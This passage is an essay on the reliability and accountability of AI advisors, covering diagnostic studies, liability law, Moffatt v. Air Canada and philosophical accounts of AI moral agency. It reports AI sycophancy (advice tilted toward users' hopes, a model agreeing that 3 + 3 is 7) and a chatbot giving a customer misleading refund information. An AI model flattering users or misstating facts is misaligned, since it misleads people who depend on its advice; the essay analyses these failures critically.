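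*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. One system, Doctorina, put the right diagnosis first in 83.5% of the simplest cases and 80.0% of the most complex. The physicians did so in 63.9% and 36.7%, though the most complex group had only 15 cases. Doctorina's advice on what to do next was less dependable. In 23 cases it got the diagnosis right but scored below "good" on tests or treatment.

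These studies marked written answers, so they don't show how patients who followed the advice would have fared. The marking may also favour the machines. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that physicians ration tests and referrals that are unlikely to help, while a model can list every one without that constraint. Wu and colleagues partly guard against this by penalising inappropriate recommendations as well as omissions. Even so, the evidence is strong enough that a patient can't assume the accountable advisor is more accurate.

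### What is redress worth?

Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding whether to sign a long lease, and a wrong recommendation would cost her £100,000. (All the figures here are invented.) A property consultant gives wrong recommendations 8% of the time. In half of those cases she can recover 60% of her loss from him, and in the other half she recovers nothing. On average, then, she gets back 30% of what an error costs her, and her expected loss is:

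0.08 × £100,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = £5,600

A software tool gives wrong recommendations 5% of the time, and its maker pays no compensation. Her expected loss from using it is 0.05 × £100,000 = £5,000. The tool is the better choice as long as it errs less than 5.6% of the time.

Someone who thinks reliability is enough can therefore agree that redress is valuable. Without redress, the consultant's errors would cost her £8,000 on average. Redress reduces that by £2,400, but a sufficiently accurate tool can make up for its absence. The 8% already includes any extra care the consultant takes because of the threat of a lawsuit.

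Averages may not be all she cares about, however:

| What she loses | Chance with the consultant | Chance with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 95% |
| £40,000 | 4% | 0% |
| £100,000 | 4% | 5% |

If losing £100,000 would bankrupt her and losing £40,000 wouldn't, she might sensibly choose the consultant, even though he is wrong more often and costs her more on average.

She also probably doesn't know either error rate. Perhaps the maker tested the tool on leases for large chains, and she thinks its error rate for shops like hers is equally likely to be 3% or 9%. Her best estimate is then 6%, which brings the expected loss to £6,000 and makes the consultant the better choice. Her figure for the consultant may be just as uncertain, since few consultants publish their error rates.

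She could ask both. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.4% of cases. But if they rely on the same out-of-date rent figures, both could be wrong in as many as 5%, and their agreement would falsely reassure her. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an AI system's usefulness as a second reader in medical diagnosis depends on whether its errors are independent of the physician's. In the comparison on 150 primary-care cases, all five AI systems missed the diagnosis in eight. In seven of those eight, every physician who answered missed it too, so a second opinion from either side would not have helped.

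Money also makes up for a bad lease better than for a ruined knee. And some wrongs don't show up in error rates. A surgeon who recommends an operation to fill her operating list betrays her patient even if he recovers well. Defenders of reliability could reply that a calculator can't betray him, which is a point in its favour, but they have less to offer a patient who has already been harmed and wants someone to explain why.

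### Test results and the case at hand

A tool that does well in tests can still do badly for the person using it. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, describes an imaginary algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory is causing severe cancers in one area, so the algorithm rightly treats unclear scans from there as serious. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still treats such scans as serious, and some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. The error is hard to spot because a patient who recovers from unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose it.

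Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for cancer care that had been successful in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Much smaller changes can also reduce reliability. When Wu and colleagues altered details of their cases without changing the right answer, every model they tested did worse.

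Scores can also leave out the steps that lead to an answer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) followed AI systems through cases step by step. Most of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision, although the judges disagreed about how severe the harm would have been.

The obvious reply is that all this shows only that some tools are less reliable than their scores suggest, not that a reliable tool would lack anything. Human experience can also fail to carry over to new cases, as when a surgeon who has mostly operated on athletes sees a frail 80-year-old. The remedy, on this view, is to test more widely and use each tool only where the tests apply. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory that does this with a voice-comparison program. The program gives a result only for recordings of a tested length, language and quality,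 and the laboratory adds peer review and controls on software updates.

The reply seems right, but it helps a laboratory more than it helps a man with an app. He can't tell whether the tests covered people like him, or whether last month's update changed anything. Like the patient who has never seen his surgeon's results, he needs other evidence of reliability. Ferrario and colleagues count accountability as such evidence. Their signs that a person and an AI system work reliably together include clear responsibility for outcomes and incentives to think critically. So accountable people still matter if reliability is the goal, but as evidence that someone is looking after the system, and the patient may never meet them.

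### Advice that pleases the user

Language models tend to give users the answers they want, which researchers call sycophancy. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, lists it among the features that bear on whether people are justified in relying on AI outputs. Sycophancy is worse than ordinary error because a sycophantic system is most likely to be wrong when its user is wrong and most needs advice. If the knee patient tells a chatbot that he dreads surgery, it may recommend waiting, even though it would have recommended the operation to someone with the same knee condition who had expressed no preference. A test that used only neutral descriptions would not reveal this.

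In 2026 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act considerately towards others, for instance by making up after a quarrel, and more dependent on the AI. Expertise may not protect users from a similar problem. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which used 61 published case records, found that what clinicians told AI systems could lead the systems to either kind of recommendation. Some of this influence is desirable, since an advisor who ignored what the clinician knew would be worse.

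Developers can test for sycophancy by adding the user's hopes and mistaken beliefs to the test cases and checking whether the recommendation changes. Human advisors flatter their clients too, and hardly anyone measures how often. But sycophancy does undermine the evidence that ordinary users get from their own experience of a system. If people favour answers that agree with them, a long run of satisfying conversations is weak evidence that the advice was good.

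People don't always prefer agreement, though. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisors to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the replies went roughly like this:

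- The first advisor recommended the party, because being there shows the friend that you care.
- The second also recommended the party, but because going would be good for your reputation.
- The third recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overstretching yourself.

Participants said they would ask the third kind of advisor in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%. The third kind argued from the participant's own values for the option those values seemed to count against. Shared reasons alone don't explain this preference, because the first kind also shared the participant's reasons and was hardly more popular than the second.

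The preference didn't last when participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the advisors' recommendations. They turned down all three AI advisors in 12% of cases when the task was to give advice, 27% when it was to draft a message and 38% when it was to act for them. Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which option each participant's values favoured. All the participants' choices were hypothetical, so the study shows which advisors people say they would pick but doesn't establish whose advice they would follow.

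It also involves decisions for which nobody could calculate an error rate, because there is no correct answer to check against. In the case of the party and the presentation, two sensible people could choose differently. A participant could judge the advisors only by whether their reasons helped her think about what she cared about. If that is what makes advice good in such cases, an advisor's record of being right can't settle whether to rely on that advisor.

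## The view that the people behind the system can answer for it

Suppose the knee patient asks a chatbot on his hospital's website what to do, and it recommends the operation. He can't sensibly blame the chatbot, but a company built it and the hospital chose to put it on the site. Some people conclude that the advice came from a responsible speaker and the machine only delivered it. The patient would have someone to complain to, and nobody would have to decide whether a machine can be a moral agent. Courts reach similar results, mostly without a theory of who was speaking.

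### Speaking as a proxy

When a spokeswoman announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station, her words commit the council rather than herself, and she may even have voted against it. Philosophers call this a proxy speech act, and they call the party it commits the principal. Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that machines could speak for people and companies in this way, and Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, try to say when they would succeed.

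Their explanation starts with commitments that nobody has yet put into words. A state that taxes everyone at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a woman with a taxable income of $50,000, even if no official has heard of her. A tax collector who writes to ask for the money puts that commitment into words. He needs the state's authority to do this, and he must stay within the state's existing commitments. If he makes up the figures, he has lied on the state's behalf.

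A machine could do the collector's job, but Green and Michel don't think every automatic letter is a speech act. A camera system that posts fines to speeding drivers conveys information much as a tyre gauge does. A machine needs something like beliefs and objectives to speak as a proxy in their sense, though it needn't be conscious. They imagine a police robot that stops drivers, asks about the circumstances, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They claimed only that such a machine was technologically possible.

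The account works well for some advice. Suppose the hospital's surgeons agree to recommend a new knee to every patient whose pain, X-rays and general health meet certain criteria, and a chatbot applies the criteria. The chatbot's statement "We recommend the operation" then expresses a decision the surgeons have already made. The patient can ask the surgeons why they chose those criteria, and the surgeons can defend or change them.

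A general-purpose chatbot is harder to fit into this view. Nobody at the company that makes it has a view about this man's knee or has adopted a rule that implies one. So when the chatbot tells him "I would have the operation", it isn't expressing a commitment the company had already made. Green and Michel's conditions therefore don't make this the company's advice, although they leave open that machines might speak in other ways.

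They also doubt that a machine could apologise sincerely, because a sincere apology takes regret, which has to be felt. If the patient wants an apology for bad advice, he will have to get it from a person.

### Commitments between particular speakers

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple assistants. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes them an apology. But Löhr denies that the account covers chatbots that hold real conversations.

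His reason is that speakers owe their commitments to the particular people they address, as in Hinchman's account of telling. By contrast, the whole community can hold a drunk driver to account. Löhr thinks philosophers writing about AI have focused on harms like the driver's and neglected what speakers owe each other.

Löhr imagines a future household assistant, "Alexa 2.0", whose manual warns that it will make mistakes for a year or so while it gets to know its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at exactly 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, because the assistant is still learning. Amazon sold a device that learns, so it has met its obligations. If anyone committed to heating the dinner, it was the assistant, which doesn't seem capable of being responsible. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks people must either widen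 the idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really speak, and he prefers to widen it.

Löhr is probably right that Amazon never promised to turn on the oven. But his example depends heavily on the manual, and a company can't settle what it owes its customers just by printing a warning. The example is also persuasive partly because the stakes are low. If the assistant had wrongly told its owner that two medicines were safe to take together, "it's still learning" would sound like an admission that Amazon shouldn't have let it answer. Löhr also says people have only words like "promise" and "state" for what chatbots do. That may be true, but Mallory's idea of make-believe explains how people could use those words without thinking a chatbot has really promised anything.

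Still, the objection points to a real difficulty, because a company can take over the duty to pay for its chatbot's bad advice more easily than the duty to explain it. Suppose a surgeon advises a patient badly and then moves abroad. The hospital can compensate the patient, and a colleague can read his notes and say what a sensible surgeon would have thought, but only the surgeon who gave the advice can say what she was thinking. A company is in the colleague's position with every answer its chatbot gives.

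### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody can answer for a learning machine predates today's chatbots. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer normally hands control to the user along with an operating manual that describes how the device will behave. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement, because nobody can write down in advance everything it will do.

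Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and it isn't an ordinary defect, since the system learns by trial and error and has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

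Another of his examples is closer to advice. Researchers had built a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. They made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but took much less precaution against false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias rejects the remedy of having a doctor check each result and take responsibility for it, because if a doctor were available, nobody would need the machine. Many people likewise ask a chatbot about their health because they can't get an appointment with a doctor.

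The main sceptical reply, which Löhr attributes to Tigard and to Köhler and colleagues, is that these cases are just accidents. If someone was careless, for instance by not testing the lift enough, that person is responsible. If everyone took reasonable care, nobody is to blame and there is no reason to look for anyone. One standard example of a gap is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who in 2018 became the first person to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Yet the human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years of supervised probation. Matthias himself accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. He describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

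Oimann and Tollon think in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that this debate largely maps onto older disputes about responsibility, including how much reactions like resentment matter. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about preventing harm and compensating victims will probably find the gap less troubling than someone who thinks a victim needs a person to resent.

The sceptics seem right about most harms, including the knee patient's infection if the recommendation to operate was sound. But calling the infection an accident doesn't explain why surgery was recommended. If a chatbot recommended it and nobody can reconstruct why, the patient lacks an explanation that a surgeon could have given him.

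It's less clear that anyone owes him an explanation. A sceptic could say that a man who chooses to consult a machine has no more claim to its reasons than a man who tosses a coin. That is fairly plausible if he downloaded the chatbot at home, but much less so if the hospital told him to use it.

### Taking responsibility

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether someone could close a responsibility gap by saying they take responsibility, much as people can permit something by saying they consent to it. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a military commander can and must accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm done by autonomous weapons under her command. He thinks people can instead make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after it has happened.

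The distinction is plausible. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son's burglary doesn't become guilty of it. But if a hospital's medical director says, "Bring any complaints about this system to me", patients can expect explanations from her and can fittingly blame her if she ignores them. She could say this after the first patient had been harmed, unlike someone who vouches for a machine before others rely on it.

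She would need something to tell them, though. She might be able to find out what information the system had about the patient, how it had performed in tests, and whether it recommended surgery for similar people. If she can't find out any of this, her offer gives patients little more than a name. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to volunteer, so a company that would rather not answer can stay silent.

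### How English law finds a person

Courts can hold people liable whether or not they accept responsibility. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out how existing English law deals with harm from AI that nobody caused deliberately. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body backed by the Ministry of Justice. It doesn't bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026).

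An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that this also rules out vicarious liability for the AI itself. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even when the employer did nothing wrong. It requires another legal person who committed the wrong, and a chatbot isn't one. However, an employer can be vicariously liable if an employee misuses a chatbot.

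Hospitals are a special case because they owe their patients a duty that they can't pass on. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe, and it would then have to try to recover some of the money from the developer. This result is close to what defenders of the proxy view want, but it rests on the hospital's duty to the patient, whether or not the tool acted as the hospital's proxy.

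In most other cases, liability depends on contracts or, where there is no contract, on negligence. A radiologist owes her patient a duty of care whether she reads the scan with or without AI. The developer of her AI tool may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The developer of the general-purpose model underlying the tool probably doesn't, because people can use such a model for almost anything, and this use may have been hard to foresee. A&O Shearman points out that the tool's developer may then be liable to its customers but unable to recover its losses from its own supplier.

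Professionals have to use AI with reasonable skill and care, judged by what competent members of their profession do. A professional who picks an unsuitable model or fails to check its output may be negligent. A radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that could have detected a cancer may also be negligent. This last possibility follows from treating AI like any other tool, though A&O Shearman says it has "raised some eyebrows". If AI systems keep outperforming doctors in studies of diagnosis, it will presumably become harder for doctors to justify working without them.

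Matthias thought unpredictability was a reason not to hold the manufacturer responsible, but the taskforce's lawyers mostly disagree. Pinsent Masons reports in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* that they think a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Whittaker adds an exception for unforeseeable harms. This exception is probably narrower than it sounds. A lift company could easily have foreseen that its system would strand somebody, even if it couldn't have known which executive. The lawyers are less confident about AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A&O Shearman reports that courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable for these agents without developing the law, which is in some tension with the claim that autonomy makes liability more likely.

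Courts can also deal with systems whose workings nobody can explain. They can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records. When several parties were careless, a court can sometimes accept that one of them materially contributed to the harm, even if the claimant can't prove that the harm would not have happened without that party's carelessness. So a patient might get compensation for a recommendation even if nobody can tell him why the system made it.

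His own conduct matters too. Mishcon de Reya repeats the taskforce's example of someone who uses AI to plan a drive and follows its route despite knowing that it passes serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. A court would probably reduce this driver's damages.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot that gave a customer bad information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but the reply linked to a page that stated the opposite.

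Moffatt also phoned the airline. An employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the refund on 17 November, and was still emailing the airline about it in February. An employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

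Air Canada told the tribunal that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline may not have meant to go that far. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

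Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless with information, not that it had promised a refund, so the case doesn't hold a company to whatever its chatbot promises. The difference matters for the proxy account because the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's policy and so didn't express one of its existing commitments. Air Canada had to pay in a case that Green and Michel's conditions don't cover. English courts would probably also treat the reply as the airline's statement. According to A&O Shearman, it is generally enough that a business presents a chatbot as communicating with its authority.

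Moffatt got some of the money back and an admission, but apparently never found out why the chatbot had got the policy wrong. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The case was easy in one respect, because an airline knows its own refund rules and can check what its chatbot tells people about them. A company whose chatbot answers questions about knee problems, leases and family disputes has no comparable set of rules to check the answers against.

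### Software as a product

Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. In the UK, as Whittaker explains, this law currently covers AI built into physical products such as robots, but probably not AI supplied purely as software. The Law Commission plans to review that limit.

The European Union has already removed it. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but in technically difficult cases a court can sometimes presume one or both. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning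 after sale when they decide whether it was defective, so the maker of Löhr's household assistant would find it harder to excuse an injury by saying that the assistant was still learning. The maker also could not use its terms and conditions to exclude this liability.

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, unless the property or data was for professional use. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves give anyone a claim. Moffatt would get nothing under it, nor would a shopkeeper who signed a bad lease because a chatbot recommended it. This is a large gap, since a lot of bad advice only costs people money. Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU dropped its plan for a separate AI Liability Directive.

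Even a patient with a physical injury may struggle to claim under the directive, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to treat joint pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A judge could see a chatbot's bad medical answer as the same sort of advice or as the malfunction of a defective machine, and it isn't yet clear which view will prevail.

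### Inviting reliance and declining responsibility

Companies that offer chatbots often tell users not to depend on them. In its December 2024 terms of use, for example, OpenAI told users not to treat its systems' output as a substitute for professional advice. It also limited its liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the past year.

A surgeon who said "I would have the operation, but don't rely on me" would be taking back what Hinchman calls the invitation to trust. A company can honestly do the same by offering its chatbot as a source of ideas for the user to check. But it can't consistently design and advertise the chatbot as something to rely on and then treat the disclaimer as overriding that message. If a chatbot has asked the knee patient how he sleeps and told him "I would have the operation", a line at the bottom of the screen saying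 that it can make mistakes will do little to change how he takes the recommendation. Surgeons make mistakes too, and the line doesn't help him judge whether this recommendation is one.

Matthias's account of operating manuals suggests that this sort of disclaimer leaves the user to bear the loss without the control that would justify making him responsible. A manual can make him responsible because it tells him how the machine will behave, which gives him control over it, but a general warning tells him only that it may misbehave. A more specific warning would be fairer. If the company said that it had never tested the system on people with diabetes, a diabetic patient would know to ask someone else.

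Disclaimers do have some legal effect. A&O Shearman reports that English courts may be less likely to treat a chatbot's statement as the provider's own if the provider clearly labels it as AI-generated and unreviewed. Even then, the provider may have implied something about how well it developed and tested the system. Under English law, businesses also can't use their terms to escape liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, though an injured user would still have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so Rivers didn't have to decide how far a company can protect itself by contract.

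### Information fiduciaries

Some legal scholars would deal with the conflict between invitation and disclaimer by imposing duties that a company can't disclaim. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, has argued since the mid-2010s that companies that collect a lot of personal information should be "information fiduciaries", owing their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. His reasons are that users depend on these companies, can't see what they do with the information, and share it because the companies have encouraged their trust.

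This is similar to Laby's explanation of why advisors are fiduciaries. Balkin first had online platforms in mind, but the argument seems to fit chatbots at least as well, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages and then ask what to do. The duties would fall on the company, so the chatbot wouldn't have to be capable of loyalty. A company that owed the knee patient loyalty couldn't take money from a clinic to have its chatbot steer him there.

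Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that company directors in the United States already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. A business that earns its money from targeted advertising makes more the longer people stay and the more they reveal. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but their income doesn't usually depend on keeping patients talking. Khan and Pozen thought a serious duty of loyalty would forbid much of what these companies do, while a weak one would make them look trustworthy without changing much. They also worried that the proposal would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up or restructuring the largest companies.

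Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders don't entitle a company to break the law, so a statute could put users first. That seems to answer the point about shareholders, but the business model still creates a conflict, and how serious it is depends on how the company earns its money. A company that charges a subscription has less reason to sell a patient's attention to advertisers, but it still gains if he enjoys the conversation enough to renew, which could favour flattering advice over good advice. A narrower rule, such as a ban on taking payment for recommendations, wouldn't prevent flattery, but it would probably be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty.

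## The view that an AI system could answer for itself

Even if a company owed the knee patient a duty of loyalty, it might be unable to tell him why its chatbot had recommended the operation. Some philosophers think an AI system could answer that question for itself, and could be at fault if its reasons were bad, though they mostly have future systems in mind. If they are right, people who think advice needs a speaker who can answer for it would have to accept such a system as an advisor.

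### Moral agency without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines computer scientists recruiting philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give the robot any ability except consciousness, so it never feels anything. Semler thinks the project could succeed because a moral agent needs four abilities, and none of them depends on feeling.

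One condition is the ability to act intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country will pack a passport for Zurich, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard and feel no longing for it.

A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Pain is a hard case, since part of knowing what pain is seems to be knowing how it feels. Semler points out that we think about other people's pain from the outside. A robot could know that people want their pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

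In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that someone would get hurt, treat this as a reason against the quick route, and let it change what he does. Moral understanding also includes being able to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, put it into one's own words and apply it to a similar case. Semler sees no step here that requires feeling.

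However, the people in Semler's examples have all felt something, even if not the particular pain they are thinking about. Perhaps moral understanding needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler admits that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that this is possible is partly speculative, but argues that opponents now have to explain what feeling adds.

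Feelings also help to motivate people, because helping others feels good and guilt feels bad. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the idea that people do everything for their own pleasure. Some people help because it is right, or for the other person's sake. A robot could likewise desire that others do well. It might even have more of these desires than selfish ones, because it would not enjoy satisfying the selfish ones.

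This reply doesn't quite show that moral motivation needs no feeling. A man who visits his sick aunt for her sake isn't doing it for pleasure, but he probably feels concern for her, and that concern may be why he goes. Semler needs a case in which feelings play no part. Kant's view that reason alone can move people to do their duty would allow for such a case, but many philosophers reject that view.

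If Semler is right, a robot that gave bad advice could explain its reasons, recognise that they were wrong and offer to make amends, all without feeling sorry. That might satisfy a patient who wants an explanation, but not one who wants the advisor to regret what happened. Semler accepts that the argument conflicts with theories that make emotions central to responsibility. Even on Semler's account, simple chatbots are not moral agents, and all AI systems are still far from becoming moral agents.

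### Commitments that hold up under pressure

Semler's argument concerns what is possible and doesn't provide a test for particular systems. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes one in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. On this account, a system is accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the norms that apply to it, such as traffic laws for a self-driving car.

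A commitment is more than a habit. Someone committed to recycling may sometimes forget, but she must be prepared to accept criticism and try to do better. Researchers can't yet find an AI system's commitments by looking inside it. Even methods for detecting a language model's beliefs often fail when researchers change the task or add a "not" to a sentence. Fleig-Goldstein therefore looks at how a system behaves as its own limits change.

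These limits can include memory, time, energy and misleading information in a conversation. A strategy is "resource-rational" if no other strategy would do better at the goal under the same limits. For example, a rule for choosing chess moves may be the best one for a program that can look five moves ahead but a poor one for a program that can look fifty ahead. If researchers let the program look further ahead and it switches to a better rule, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards winning. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity towards that goal.

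Commitments come in degrees. Let F(A) be the set of constraints under which system A stops doing as well as it could. Then A is more strongly committed to the goal than B if

F(A) ⊂ F(B)

A is more committed than B if every constraint that makes A fail also makes B fail, and B fails under some others too. Many pairs can't be ranked. For example, one vegan eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else, and another only to avoid offending a host. Neither is more committed, because they give way under different constraints.

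Researchers could test a medical chatbot this way, assuming its goal is to recommend what is best for the patient. They could withhold the knee patient's notes and see whether it asks about diabetes. They could also limit it to two questions and see whether it picks the important ones, or have the patient insist on something false about the risks and see whether it gives in.

Language models have improved on simple tests of this kind. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, often agreed when a user said that 3 + 3 was 7, while GPT-4 kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that current models have real but limited commitments to norms of rationality. Their failures are often unlike human ones. For example, some image generators drew an elephant when a user asked for a room without one, then apologised and drew another elephant.

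The reason for a failure affects how people should respond to it. A driver who misses a speed-limit sign because another car is overtaking her dangerously has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If the police repeatedly catch her driving drunk, she should lose her licence. Fleig-Goldstein thinks people will have to make similar distinctions for AI systems, and that a system isn't competent enough to be accountable if it can't correct itself after people point out its errors.

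The test may be too easy to pass. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster that ordered bread online whenever the bread box was empty would be committed to toasting, though too weakly to be a responsible agent. But a stronger commitment doesn't seem to make the toaster responsible either. Even if it overcame every obstacle to making toast, there would be no point in blaming it when the toast was late.

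Fleig-Goldstein could reply that responsibility requires a commitment to moral or rational norms, and that toasting is not such a norm. But it is hard to tell which norm a system is committed to. A chatbot trained to satisfy its users might pass many tests of whether it is committed to giving good advice, because good advice usually satisfies people. The most informative tests would be those in which the best advice is unwelcome.

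A system might also pursue a goal persistently without treating failure as wrong. Fleig-Goldstein tries to capture this difference too, using the example of two starving vegans on a desert island. Both eat meat, but the first thinks this is wrong and the second thinks veganism makes an exception for survival. A drug that strengthened their willpower might stop the first from eating meat, but it wouldn't change what the second does. The example is ingenious, but it shows only which goal each vegan has. A chess program that plays better with more memory has also fallen short of its goal because of a limit, and it doesn't follow that the program thinks losing is wrong.

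### Companies as accountable agents

People already blame companies, which have no single mind. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that some organised groups are agents in their own right. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) adds that when such groups are moral agents, they can bear responsibility that isn't reducible to that of their members.

A vote illustrates the argument most clearly. Suppose three surgeons form a committee to advise the knee patient and agree to recommend the operation only if his pain is bad enough and he is fit enough.

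| | Is his pain bad enough? | Is he fit enough? | Should he have the operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeon B | Yes | No | No |
| Surgeon C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two reasons and then applies its rule, it will recommend the operation, even though two of its three surgeons would advise against it. The committee can give the patient reasons for the recommendation, but it would be odd to treat the recommendation as just the sum of the surgeons' opinions.

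Much still seems to depend on the surgeons, who examined the patient, agreed on the rule and will have to read his complaint if things go wrong. They can see that their procedure produced a bad recommendation, feel bad about it and change the procedure. Semler acknowledges that companies have conscious members, and avoids relying on companies for this reason.

Suppose three simple programs replaced the surgeons and voted in the same way. The committee's structure would be unchanged, so if structure alone made it accountable, it would be as accountable as before. This is hard to believe, because none of its members would understand the patient's complaint. More sophisticated programs might understand it, but then the argument would depend on their abilities, and the comparison with companies would no longer help. So the example of companies supports the idea that an accountable agent needn't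 have a single mind, but not that it can do without minds.

List has also proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral or someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that such agreements can fill a responsibility gap only where there is an independent reason to hold a group responsible. On that view, an agreement can't make an AI system answerable for its advice, though it can help settle which people or organisations are.

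### Zombies and remorse

Semler's robot resembles what Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, calls a moral zombie, a being that acts just like a person but feels nothing. If a woman asks the zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, it will move, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks a being that feels nothing can't value anything or act for moral reasons. Its "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps weighted by number. She says we need to have felt some pain, though not every kind, to understand other people's.

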